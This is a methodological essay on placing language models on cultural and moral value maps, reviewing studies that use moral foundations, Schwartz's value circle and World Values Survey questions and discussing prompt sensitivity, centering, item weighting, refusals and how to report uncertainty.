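The new estimates followed the questionnaire more closely, especially for loyalty, authority and purity. Greco and colleagues repeated the analysis with two smaller models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Many of the same links appeared, but the full sets of variables differed. For care, the only variable chosen for Qwen was religiosity, which was not among the six chosen for gpt-oss.

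They conclude that care, equality and, to a lesser extent, proportionality appear "culturally-invariant", and they explain this by the distinction between individualizing and binding foundations. Their own averages for gpt-oss point to something else:

| Character's priorities | Equality | Proportionality | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materialist | 1.81 | 4.82 | 3.32 |
| Mixed | 2.44 | 4.51 | 3.48 |
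| Postmaterialist | 2.76 | 4.19 | 3.48 |

Equality rises by 0.94 points from the first row to the last, slightly more than the 0.89-point difference in authority between the least and most religious characters, which the researchers count as a cultural effect. Proportionality falls at the same time, so a merged fairness score would barely move. Ana and Ben disagree in the same way, and grouping both scales under "individualizing" makes that disagreement easy to overlook.

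The choice of variables may also explain why the binding foundations responded more. Several loyalty items are about loyalty to one's country, which is close to national pride, but none of the ten variables is about helping people who suffer. Care also had little room to vary because at least half the characters scored a perfect 5 in nearly every group.

This comparison used no human answers. One language model turned the variables into characters and answered for them, and another supplied the ratings. The results show that models associate patriotism with loyalty and religion with purity, as many people would. Greco and colleagues also gave every combination equal weight, though they acknowledge that some may be rare or implausible in real populations. A stronger test would use people who had answered both questionnaires.

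Atari and colleagues provide some evidence from humans, using a separate index of cultural distance from the United States. Greater distance correlated at .43 with purity, .25 with loyalty, and .15 to .18 with the other four foundations. Purity and loyalty again rank highest, but authority does not, and the index explains less than a fifth of the variance even for purity.

The cultural map would be worse than the ten variables for recovering the moral foundations, since it keeps only two coordinates. National pride and the importance of God both move a person toward the traditional end of the same axis, so a very proud character with no religion can land at about the same point on it as a religious one with no national pride. Based on gpt-oss averages, the first would score around 4.6 on loyalty and 2.6 on purity, and the second around 2.8 and 4.1. Recovering the foundations requires knowing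 pride and religion separately, but the axis adds them together.

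## Using Schwartz's basic values as the axes

Schwartz's system gives each person ten scores, more than the cultural map or the moral foundations, and includes a theory of how the ten values relate. Researchers can therefore check whether a model's answers fit together the way people's answers do. But ten scores are still a summary, and the result depends on which survey items go into each score.

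### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz placed values close together if a person can pursue them in the same decision, and far apart if they conflict. Defying authority, for example, satisfies both self-direction and stimulation but conflicts with conformity, so he put self-direction next to stimulation and far from conformity. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, also explain the order by whether a value concerns outcomes for oneself or for others, and by whether people pursue it to avoid anxiety or to grow.

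They also split the ten values into 19 narrower ones. The table lists the values in their order around the circle, so universalism, in the last row, is next to self-direction, in the first.

| Higher-order group | Value | What it aims at | Refined values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | independent thought and action | thought; action |
| | Stimulation | excitement and novelty | stimulation |
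| Shared with self-enhancement | Hedonism | pleasure | hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | success by social standards | achievement |
| | Power | status, control of people and resources | dominance; resources |
| Conservation | Security | safety and stability | face (public image); personal; societal |
| | Tradition | keeping customs and religion | tradition |
| | Conformity | restraint, following rules | rules; interpersonal; humility |
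| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | welfare of people close to oneself | dependability; caring |
| | Universalism | welfare of all people and nature | concern; nature; tolerance |

The boundaries between values are partly a matter of convenience. Schwartz compares the circle of values to the continuum of colors, and he wrote in 1992 that the way he divided it "is arbitrary". Researchers can use 19, ten, four or even two values, depending on their purpose.

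Merging values hides some disagreements, as it did with equality and proportionality. For example, someone who cares mostly about family and friends can get the same self-transcendence score as someone who cares mostly about strangers and nature.

Even the ten values can be too broad. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study of attitudes to immigration in Italy, Spain and Germany that separated two kinds of security. People who valued the stability of society were much more likely to think immigration had bad consequences, while valuing personal safety made no difference. A single security score would have obscured this result.

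Schwartz and his colleagues tested the 19 values on 6,059 people in ten countries with a new 57-item questionnaire. After they dropped nine items, the comparative fit index was .915 in the samples that used a six-point scale, above the usual minimum of .90. The index fell to .886 when they grouped the 19 values back into ten.

### Drawing the circle

Researchers usually check the order of the values with multidimensional scaling. They calculate how strongly each pair of items correlates, and a program then arranges the items on a plane so that those with strong positive correlations are close together and those with weak or negative correlations are far apart. If the theory is right, the values should form a circle in the predicted order.

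A two-dimensional map usually can't reproduce the distance between every pair of items. Stress-1 measures the misfit as the square root of the ratio of the summed squared errors in the distances to the summed squared distances. Zero is a perfect fit. For 48 items and 3,250 people in nine countries, Schwartz and colleagues got .19, which means that the typical error is about a fifth of the typical distance. They also report that the map accounts for .96 of the dispersion, which is the same result in squared units (1 − .19² ≈ .96).

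The values mostly fell in the predicted order. The main exception was that benevolence and universalism changed places in all 15 samples, except for one part of universalism in three of them. The two refined power values also lay toward the outside of the circle in every sample, and tradition did in 12. The program started from the theorized circle, which could have favored the theory, but a different starting arrangement gave very similar results.

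The .96 is easy to misread because the points on this plane are survey items, whereas the points on a value map are people, countries or models. A good fit means that two dimensions are enough to show which values go together, but two scores may still be too few to describe a person.

A two-dimensional map can match the order of the correlations between values perfectly and still leave out most of the variance in people's scores. Suppose ten values are evenly spaced around a circle, and each pair correlates at 0.2 times the cosine of the angle between them, so neighbors correlate at .16 and opposites at −.20. Scaling that uses only the order of the correlations, the method Schwartz and colleagues used in their separate samples, would place the values in a perfect circle with zero stress. Yet the first two principal components would reproduce only 36 percent of the variance in people's scores,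 compared with 20 percent if the values were uncorrelated.

### Subtracting a person's average

Some people rate everything highly, so researchers who use Schwartz's questionnaires usually center the answers by subtracting each person's average rating from each of their ratings. The centered ratings show priorities, or how important each value is relative to the person's other values.

Here are three invented people who rate three values from 1 to 6:

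| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Power | Average | After centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | +1, 0, −1 |
| David | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | +1, 0, −1 |
| Emma | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | −1, 0, +1 |

Before centering, Carla is 5.20 from David and only 2.83 from Emma, even though Emma's priorities are opposite to Carla's. After centering, Carla is zero from David and still 2.83 from Emma.

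Centering helps if David simply avoids high numbers, but it removes a real difference if he cares less than Carla about all three values. We can't tell from the ratings alone which is the case. The same problem arose with the moral foundations of Egypt and Japan, where centering would shrink a distance of 3.58 to about half a point.

Centering also makes the scores depend on one another. If a model rates one of the ten values a point higher and the rest the same, its centered score on that value rises by 0.9 and its other nine centered scores fall by 0.1 each. A centered score can therefore fall even when the model didn't rate that value lower.

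### The same value, different acts

People in Turkey value equality about as much as other Europeans do, but they support gender equality less. In most of the other countries, people who value equality more also tend to support gender equality more, but in Turkey the relationship is slightly negative. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to introduce value instantiation, the concrete acts and situations that people connect with an abstract value.

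In one study, researchers asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and Britain to describe situations in which a given value mattered. The study covered 23 of Schwartz's values, with about 35 people per value in each country. For protecting the environment, 62 percent of the Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3 percent of the Indians. For creativity, 57 percent of the British participants mentioned art, compared with 6 percent of the Indians. Some Brazilians associated family security with electric fences.

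These were the only two large differences between countries by the researchers' criterion, and people within each country disagreed a great deal. Across all 23 values, there were only seven cases in Brazil and Britain where at least half the participants gave the same example, and none in India. However, many Indian participants wrote short answers in imperfect English, which made them harder to interpret.

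In the second study, 677 students in Brazil and Britain chose which of six values each act on a list promoted. The Brazilians matched 94 of 138 acts to the expected value, and the British matched 110 of 137. People could often recognize an act as an example of a value even when few others in their country had thought of it. The abstract values therefore have much the same meaning in both countries.

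A few acts produced sharp disagreement. Asked about "living your own life and not following the crowd", 84 percent of the Brazilians chose self-discipline and 83 percent of the British chose freedom. Schwartz places self-discipline under conformity and freedom under self-direction, on the opposite side of the circle.

Adding more axes of the same kind can't recover these differences, because the ratings never contained them. Two people may both rate protecting the environment 6 out of 6, one thinking of recycling and the other of giving up short flights. Splitting universalism into three narrower values doesn't help, because the new questions are still about abstract goals. Researchers have to ask about specific acts, as they did in Turkey with the question about gender equality.

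Users often ask chatbots what to do, and a model could match a country's rating of environmental protection exactly and still recommend acts that few people there associate with that value. A better country average wouldn't solve this problem, since Hanel and colleagues found that people's examples of a value usually varied more within countries than between them.

### Do a model's answers form the circle?

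In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (2024), Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues tested whether values that go together in people also go together in language models. They gave six models a 57-item questionnaire on Schwartz's 19 values, asking all the questions in one session, and repeated this 300 times for each of five prompts. They compared the results with answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

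The basic prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions. Three others had the model answer as someone with a particular name, as someone of a given age, gender, occupation and hobby, or as a character the model had generated. The fifth, called a Value Anchor, described a person by a single value, such as "obeying all rules and laws".

The researchers drew a map of the 19 values for each model and prompt, rotated and shifted it to line up with the human map, and added up the squared differences in position. Zero would be a perfect match. These are the results with the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their answers, set to zero:

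| Model | Basic | Value Anchor | Demographic | Invented character | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 27B | – | 0.16 | – | 0.31 | 0.23 |

The Value Anchor gave the best match for every model. At a higher temperature, it was still best or tied for best, except with Gemma 2 27B, where the demographic prompt did slightly better (0.15 versus 0.17).

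Models reproduced the average importance of each value more easily. For many combinations of model and prompt, the model's ranking of the 19 values correlated with the human ranking at more than .8. A model can therefore put benevolence near the top and power at the bottom, as people do, without reproducing how the values vary together.

Rozen and colleagues also explain why the Value Anchor works. When they told a model to emphasize one value, it also gave high ratings to neighboring values and low ratings to those across the circle. In most of the models, the ratings rose and fell around the circle roughly like a sine wave.

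A wave of this kind is enough to produce the whole circle. If the rating of each value depends on the cosine of its angle from the anchor, the correlation between two values across a full set of anchors is the cosine of the angle between them. With 19 evenly spaced values, neighbors would correlate at .95. Schwartz and colleagues found no correlation above .80 among their 19 factors, and the average was .18. Model personas could therefore reproduce the right circle even if their ratings depended much more on a single value than real people's do. Comparing shapes is a poor test for this because it mainly shows which values go together, and much less how strongly.

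The good match shows that the models had learned which values people tend to combine. But, as with any test by imitation, their default answers may not follow the same pattern. With the basic prompt, the models either gave nearly the same answers every time or contradicted themselves on questions about the same value. Part of the bad fit may therefore only reflect too little variation to analyze. Rozen and colleagues conclude that models can't be treated as individuals with a coherent set of priorities, though the models they tested are now several generations old.

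### 106 models and 95,000 people

By contrast, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models have an internal value system, and that it is more concentrated than that of any human population.

The study put 242 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey to 106 models, 23 closed and 83 open. Each question came with 625 backgrounds, one for each combination of five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, community risk and social hierarchy, which made about 150,000 queries per model. The human data came from about 95,000 survey respondents.

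The World Values Survey doesn't sort its questions by Schwartz's values, so the researchers had five language models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1) label each question with the values it reflected, and used the majority's labels. They then rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1. A person's score on each of the ten values is the equally weighted average of their answers to the questions assigned to it. A question assigned to two values counts toward both.

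Next they treated each country's people as a cloud of points in a space with ten dimensions, and each model's answers across the 625 backgrounds as another cloud. They measured the gap between two clouds with the Wasserstein distance, which has two parts:

(distance)² = (distance between the centers)² + (difference in spread and shape)

The two most distant countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were farther than that from even their closest country. On average, the distance between the centers accounted for about 91.9 percent of the squared gap. Of 21 representative models, 11 had less spread than any country.

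The researchers sorted the human respondents into five groups and found the group nearest to each model. Most leading models were nearest to the "Dynamic Challenger", the rarest group, which made up 10.5 percent of respondents and scored high on stimulation, power and self-direction. This was true of nine of the 12 closed models listed, six of them from OpenAI, but only one of the ten open models.

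### How narrow is the cluster?

The reported distances don't fit well with a single narrow cluster. Among the closed models, Doubao 1.5 is 0.536 from the average human and Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.505, so they must be at least 0.97 apart, assuming both distances use the ten scores. That is twice the largest distance between countries. OpenAI's models are at more similar distances from the human average, from 0.952 to 1.138, so the concentration may be partly due to similarity among models from the same company.

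The small spread in each model's answers is also less surprising given how it was measured. The human spread is across individuals who each gave one answer per question, while a model's spread is across settings, with its possible answers in each setting averaged according to their probabilities. A model equally likely to choose 1 or 10 in every setting would score 5.5 each time and have no spread.

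The backgrounds may also have moved the centers. People answered the survey without first reading about economic pressure or a risk to their community. If the lowest level of each factor means the factor is absent, only one of the 625 backgrounds has no such pressure. Zhang and colleagues found that these backgrounds shift the models' scores and that social norms significantly affect eight of the ten values.

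### How much depends on the item weights

Nearly all of the gap comes from the centers, and each center is a set of averages over assigned questions, so the gap depends heavily on which questions are assigned to which values. The study gives the example of a question about how important friends are in a person's life. All five language models assigned it to stimulation and conformity, and the study treats their agreement as a sign of high confidence. But Schwartz defines benevolence as concern for people with whom one is in frequent contact, and his own survey measures it partly by loyalty to friends. The models' agreement is weak evidence because they may share the same mistakes. Several of the five are also among the models the study evaluates.

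Assigning a question to a different value can change the distance even when the answers stay the same. Suppose a model scores 0.4 higher than a country on the importance of friends, 0.4 higher on novelty and 0.4 lower on helping neighbors. If friends and novelty count as stimulation and helping neighbors as benevolence, the model is 0.4 too high on stimulation and 0.4 too low on benevolence, for a distance of 0.57. If friends count as benevolence instead, the two differences on that value cancel, and the distance falls to 0.40.

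Zhang and colleagues also do not report results with centered scores. A model that scored 0.15 higher than a country on all ten values would be 0.15 × √10 = 0.47 away from it, almost the largest distance between any two countries, even though its priorities were identical. On a question with four possible answers, 0.15 is less than half the gap between adjacent answers. A slight tendency to endorse whatever the question mentions could therefore account for much of a model's distance.

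The overall level of scores also matters in the human data. One of the five groups, with 24.4 percent of respondents, scores low on all ten values and might not exist if the scores were centered. The researchers call its members "Quiet Conformists", although they score low on conformity and their three highest listed scores are for self-direction, stimulation and universalism.

If a model and a country gave identical answers to all 242 questions, their scores would be identical under any assignment of weights. The gap therefore means that the models answer some questions differently from the people of every country, at least under these prompts. There is much weaker evidence that the models' answers favor stimulation and power, or that they differ from countries' answers more than countries differ from each other once overall level is removed.

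To help settle this, the researchers could center the scores, have human experts assign the questions, and use only the background without any pressure. They could also shuffle the questions among the ten values at random many times. If the models still lay outside the range of countries after shuffling, the result would reflect their survey answers in general and have little to do with Schwartz's values. The same checks matter for the second half of the study, which uses the ten scores as targets for prompting and training.

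## Placing a language model on the map

Tao and colleagues turned a model's ten answers into one pair of coordinates, and several later studies have repeated their procedure on newer models. Rewording the prompt can move a model's position a long way, even though it looks as exact as a country's. Some models have no position because they refuse to answer.

### From ten answers to a point

Tao and colleagues started with the answers of 393,536 people surveyed between 2005 and 2022. The two axes they fitted to these individual answers account for 39 percent of the variation among people, while those of the rebuilt map described earlier account for 71 percent of the variation among country means. Five countries dropped out because at least one of the ten questions had no valid answers there, leaving 107 countries and territories.

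Each prompt began with "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question". The question followed, with an instruction for the model to reply with only a number or an option. The researchers repeated this with nine other descriptions, such as "a typical person", "an individual" and "a world citizen". They asked each version only once because they had set the temperature to zero.

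They then standardized each answer using the human data. Daryani and colleagues report a mean of 3.58 and a standard deviation of 3.21 for the homosexuality question among pooled survey respondents, so an answer of 10 is (10 − 3.58) / 3.21 = 2.0 standard deviations above the human mean. Applying the human loadings and the rescaling to the standardized answers gives a point, and the model's position is the average of the ten points.

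The trust question shows a problem with this. A model can only answer 1 or 2, and both are outside the range of country means. A model that always gives the same answer is treated like a country where everyone agrees. If it answers 1 for seven of the ten descriptions and 2 for the rest, it averages 1.3, close to the Dutch mean of 1.33. But the Dutch mean is 1.33 because people gave different answers, whereas the model averages 1.3 because it changed its answer when the description used a synonym.

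### Five GPT models, with and without a country

The five models date from 2020 to 2024, so their positions are now mainly of historical interest. All five were on the self-expression side of the map. GPT-4o was closest to Finland (0.20 units) and Andorra (0.21), and farthest from Jordan (4.10) and Libya (4.00). GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden. The models differed more on the traditional/secular-rational axis, with no trend over time. Tao and colleagues suggest that the English prompts, the training text or the values of the American developers could explain why the models lean toward self-expression, but their study design can't separate these causes.

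For cultural prompting, they told the model that it was born and living in a particular country, and measured the distance to that country again:

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries where the distance fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
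| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The last column, which gives the often-quoted 71 to 81 percent for the three later models, doesn't show how much prompting helped. GPT-3 moved closer to more countries than GPT-4o did, but its average distance fell by only 0.28 units, compared with 0.85 for GPT-4o.

Naming the country in the prompt cut GPT-4o's distance to Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36, but raised its distance to Finland from 0.20 to 2.43 and to Switzerland from 0.45 to 2.48. Its short default distance to Finland therefore didn't show that it could reproduce Finns' views, because its answers were much further from theirs when it was asked to answer as a Finn.

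### How much of a position is noise

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the procedure on 12 models in an August 2026 study. They made 30 wordings by combining the ten descriptions with three tones: the original neutral one, a friendly one ("We'd love to hear your genuine perspective") and a combative one ("Answer the following survey question directly and decisively"). They also gave each model one fixed wording ten times with different random seeds, which change the random choices a model makes while writing.

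For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the ten repeated answers, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 wordings, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. On homosexuality, for example, the answers of the Chinese model Yi-6B had a standard deviation of 1.95 across seeds and 1.54 across wordings, while the standard deviation of the models' averages was 2.16. The ratio is (1.95 + 1.54) / 2.16 = 1.62. A ratio above 1 means that a model's own answers vary more than the models differ from one another.

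Of the 117 model-question pairs that had a ratio, 49 had a ratio above 1, including 14 above 2. The median was 0.87. AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic speakers, had the highest ratio, 5.56, on the abortion question. Abortion also had the highest median of the ten questions (1.38), and the index of qualities to teach children had the lowest (0).

| Model | Self-expression | Secular-rational | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
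|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
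| Llama3.1-8B | – | – | 4 of 8 |
| AceGPT-7B | – | – | 4 of 9 |

The coordinates don't show which models are noisy. Yi-6B has the most unreliable answers in the table, yet its position is only 0.08 units from (3.35, 0.50), the average of the earlier GPT models. Someone who saw only the map would take this for an excellent replication. Qwen2.5-3B has the steadiest answers, but its position is off the top of the plotted map and it doesn't resemble any country.

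Changing the prompt's tone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.41 units and Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. Nguyen and Ahmad note that the larger shift is comparable to the distances between countries. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone pushed models toward self-expression and secular-rational values, so a researcher who uses either tone will tend to find a model more liberal.

A model can also have a low ratio and still be unstable. The median ratio for the homosexuality question was only 0.57, partly because several models nearly always answered 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its first answer in 25 of the other 29 wordings, but its ratio was also 0.57 because the models' averages on this question are so far apart.

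### What the ratio measures

The threshold of 1 is somewhat arbitrary. Nguyen and Ahmad add the two kinds of noise and call the sum a conservative upper bound. If the two are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. For Qwen2.5-7B on national pride, adding gives (0.48 + 0.50) / 0.70 = 1.41, while the square-root method gives 0.99, just under the threshold. OpenAI's models answered at their default temperature throughout, so their variation across wordings already includes some random variation, which the ratio counts twice.

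A larger problem is that the denominator measures how much models differ from one another, while a claim that a model resembles Finland depends on how much countries differ. On happiness, GPT-4o's two standard deviations add up to 0.70 points, and the ratio is 1.19. The country means for happiness span only 0.87 points, so GPT-4o's answer is even less informative than its ratio suggests.

The figures for national goals may also contain an error. The index runs from 1 to 3, so the standard deviation of 30 answers can't exceed about 1.02. The study reports 1.14 for GPT-4o and 1.04 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Perhaps the analysis used the goals' positions in the list, from 1 to 4, instead of the index. Those positions have no meaningful order, because the first and third goals are materialist and the second and fourth are postmaterialist.

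The coordinates are still imprecise, because the shifts caused by tone don't depend on the ratio. Noise in the separate questions could have canceled out when the axes combined them, but for Mistral-7B it clearly did not.

Nguyen and Ahmad recommend excluding questions with a ratio above 1 from any claim about a model's culture. That would remove a median of four of the ten questions per model, often including the one on abortion. The questions removed would also differ between models, so the models' positions would no longer be comparable. I would keep all ten questions and show the uncertainty.

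### What survived

All ten models with a position were on the self-expression side under the neutral prompt, including the four from China. Tao and colleagues found the same lean, and it now appears in models from several companies and countries.

Despite this agreement, the models don't cluster in one place on the map. The average position of the ten models is (2.97, 0.59), only 0.39 units from the earlier GPT average, but the models are on average 2.1 units from that point. On the secular-rational axis they range from −1.72 to 3.96. One can reasonably say that these models lean toward self-expression values, but not that they share the values of Protestant Europe.

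The study's results may not hold for current leading models, because nine of the 12 models tested are small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o is several generations old. Anthropic's interface doesn't let researchers set a seed, so the study records no random variation for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and understates that model's noise. All the prompts were in English, even for models made for Chinese or Arabic speakers.

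### Changing the language

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) tested whether the language of a prompt affects a model's answers. They put 63 questions from Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey to ten models in 11 languages, and collected 332,640 responses. Each language stood for one country, such as Hindi for India, Dutch for the Netherlands and Arabic for Egypt.

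The study compared three ways of prompting a model to answer as people from a given country would: translating the prompt and asking for the perspective of "a human", translating it and naming the nationality, and naming the nationality in English. Across 23 World Values Survey questions, the average correlation between a model's answers and those of the country's people was .47 with translation alone, .57 with translation and nationality, and .55 with nationality in English. Naming the nationality therefore helped more than translating the prompt, and doing both added little.

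These averages hide large differences between countries. When the English prompt named the nationality, the correlation was .92 for the Netherlands and .20 for India. Under nearly every prompt, including most prompts that named another country, the models' answers stayed closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Japanese respondents' answers on these questions also correlate strongly with those of the other three countries, so Japan is less of an outlier in this group than it seems.

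Translating a prompt into a population's language sometimes moved a model's answers further from that population's instead of closer. On a scale where 1 means very important and 4 means not at all important, Egyptians gave religion an average of 1.03. DeepSeek's model gave it 3.50 when asked in Arabic and 3.00 when asked in Chinese.

The models varied least on some of the questions where countries differ most. For people's answers on homosexuality, the standard deviation between countries was 59 percent of the mean. For models' answers, it was 10 percent when only the prompt's language changed and 29 percent when the English prompt named a nationality. On abortion, the figures were 45, 7 and 18 percent. Both questions are among the ten used to place countries on the map, so a model that barely changes these answers must change others to move closer to a distant country.

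This study measured correlations between sets of answers rather than distances on the map. A correlation does not depend on the overall level of the answers, so a model could score well while giving consistently higher ratings than people do.

### Refused questions and missing positions

Llama3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 wordings, and AceGPT-7B refused the one on national pride. Each coordinate combines all ten answers, so Nguyen and Ahmad could not place either model.

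These refusals depend partly on the settings. The researchers ran the 30 wordings at temperature zero. When they repeated the fixed wording at a temperature of 1, AceGPT-7B answered the national pride question in five out of ten attempts, and Llama3.1-8B answered the one on homosexuality in three but never answered the one on abortion. Other models refused only some of the time. Mistral-7B gave a usable answer on abortion in 18 of the 30 wordings and still has a position in the table.

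Nguyen and Ahmad argue that safety training makes models avoid exactly the questions on which cultures differ most. Their explanation is plausible. Because people disagree about sexuality, survey researchers find questions about it useful for separating countries, and developers train models to be careful about it. The answers missing from a model's results are therefore not missing at random.

But controversy can't be the whole explanation. Llama3.1-8B almost always answered the question about the importance of God, which is more closely tied to its axis than the questions about homosexuality, abortion or national pride. When a prompt names no country, "an average human being" has no nationality to be proud of, so Daryani and colleagues left the national pride question out of those prompts. In the study by Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, 93.5 percent of replies were valid, but a question about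 pride in one's citizenship had the fewest valid replies, followed by one about abortion. Some of those refusals may be sensible responses to a question that doesn't apply.

Human surveys have gaps in similar places. Daryani and colleagues had to drop the questions on homosexuality and abortion for Egypt, Peru and Turkey, and they found that missing items were concentrated in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. Of the European Social Survey questions used in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), people most often declined the two that asked where they stood on the left-right scale and whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. At least one language model refused each of these completely, so the main analysis excluded both. Comparing only the questions that everyone answers will tend to make models and populations look more alike than they are.

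Treating refusals as perfectly stable answers would be wrong, because a model that never answers would then have zero noise. Rewording the question to avoid refusals isn't safe either. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B had refused the original question. With that wording, the item's median ratio was 1.45. When they returned to the survey's wording, the ratio fell to 0.95 and AceGPT-7B's refusals reappeared.

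They also tried filling in AceGPT-7B's missing answer with a neutral value, only as an illustration. This put the model near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern or North African country nearby. They don't recommend filling in a single value, which treats a refusal as if it were as precise as an answer.

### Differences between countries and changes over time

In a September 2026 study, Daryani and colleagues asked a model to estimate how a population's answers would be distributed, instead of telling it to be an average person. One prompt began "Consider adults living in Argentina in 2017". Asking for a distribution solves the problem with the trust question, because a model can estimate that, say, 20 percent of Argentines trust other people. It may also reduce sensitivity to wording. They cite an experiment with World Values Survey questions in which rewording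 the prompt barely changed the estimated distributions, with correlations above .96.

The resulting positions reflect a model's knowledge of a country rather than the answers it would give for itself. The four models were also much newer: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The researchers compared them with survey results from 40 countries between about 1999 and 2023.

When the prompt named a country, the average distance to its most recent position ranged from 0.153 units for Gemini to 0.238 for Qwen, compared with 0.49 to 0.62 when the prompt named none. The average country is 0.40 units from the center of the map, so the models located most named countries fairly well. Iran had the smallest average error (0.09) and Thailand the largest (0.40). Three of the models still placed countries too far toward self-expression, by 0.04 to 0.12 units on average, but Gemini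 did not.

The models were much worse at describing change. For the ten countries that had moved in a clear direction over the period, the models reproduced a median of between 45 percent (Claude) and 68 percent (Qwen) of the movement. For four countries that had hardly moved, every model produced more movement than the surveys show. Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt barely affected accuracy.

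Most countries moved toward secular-rational and self-expression values, so a model could get the direction right by moving every country that way. To check for this, the researchers shuffled each model's steps between periods, comparing, for example, its change for 2005–2012 with the actual change in 2012–2017. If a model's steps reflect when a country changed, shuffling should make the match worse. It clearly did for Gemini, barely for Claude, and not detectably for GPT and Qwen in the main test.

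Reversals were even harder to reproduce. Six countries, including India, Japan and Zimbabwe, had sharply reversed direction at some point. A reversal counted as reproduced if the model's path turned by at least 120 degrees in the same survey wave and covered at least half the real distance. This happened in four of 24 cases.

One of their other results is less convincing. They looked for the survey wave closest to each model's picture of a country, and concluded that the models were 4.5 to 7 years behind the latest survey on average. But there is no later survey to match, so errors in a model's placement can never produce a negative lag. Picking one of each country's three or four waves at random would give an average lag of about 1.2 waves. Claude's average was 0.97, with a 95 percent interval from 0.69 to 1.25, which is compatible with chance. Gemini and Qwen, at about 0.7 waves, did better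 than chance.

The shortfall in movement doesn't have this problem. A model that places a country accurately today may therefore still be a poor guide to where its people were ten years ago or where they are heading. The surveys also go out of date, and a model that correctly reflected a recent change would score worse against an old country mean.

### Reporting a position with its uncertainty

A hypothetical model has an average position of (2.8, 0.5) with neutral prompts, (3.0, 0.8) with friendly ones and (3.5, 1.1) with combative ones. Country A is at (2.6, 0.4) and country B at (3.6, 1.2). The model is 0.22 units from A and 1.06 from B with neutral prompts, but 1.14 from A and 0.14 from B with combative ones. Its average over all three tones is (3.1, 0.8), which is 0.64 from both countries. A paper that used only neutral prompts would report a close match with A, and its map would not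 show that the match depends on tone.

To draw an uncertainty region, a researcher can plot a separate point for each of the 30 wordings. Let m be their average and S their covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each coordinate and how the two vary together. If the points roughly follow a normal distribution, about 95 percent of single wordings should give a point p inside the ellipse

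(p − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (p − m) ≤ 5.99

If the standard deviations are 0.4 horizontally and 0.3 vertically, the ellipse extends 0.98 units to each side of the average and 0.73 units above and below it. A useful report of this model would include the following:

| | Invented model |
|---|---|
| Average position | (3.1, 0.8) |
| Region for 95% of single wordings | ellipse from 2.1 to 4.1 across and 0.1 to 1.5 up |
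| Average by tone | neutral (2.8, 0.5), friendly (3.0, 0.8), combative (3.5, 1.1) |
| Nearer country | A with neutral and friendly prompts, B with combative ones |
| Refused questions | none |

The region for the average itself is smaller. Dividing S by 30 would shrink the horizontal margin from 0.98 to 0.18, but this would be valid only if the 30 wordings were independent. They aren't, because ten of them share each tone, and three tones are too few to infer much about all the ways a user might phrase a question. The wider ellipse is also more relevant to a user, who will write only one prompt.

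Researchers who report intervals for distances should state what varies. Daryani and colleagues report Gemini's average distance as 0.153, with a 95 percent interval from 0.124 to 0.182, and Claude's as 0.177, with an interval from 0.146 to 0.208. The difference is 0.024, with an interval from −0.007 to 0.055, so they don't claim that Gemini is more accurate than Claude. They calculated these intervals by repeatedly resampling the 40 countries, so the intervals show how much the average depends on the choice of countries, but not how much it depends on wording.

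The plot should also show the range that real countries cover. Greco and colleagues drew a rectangle around that range on their map of invented characters, so a reader can see which points fall outside it.

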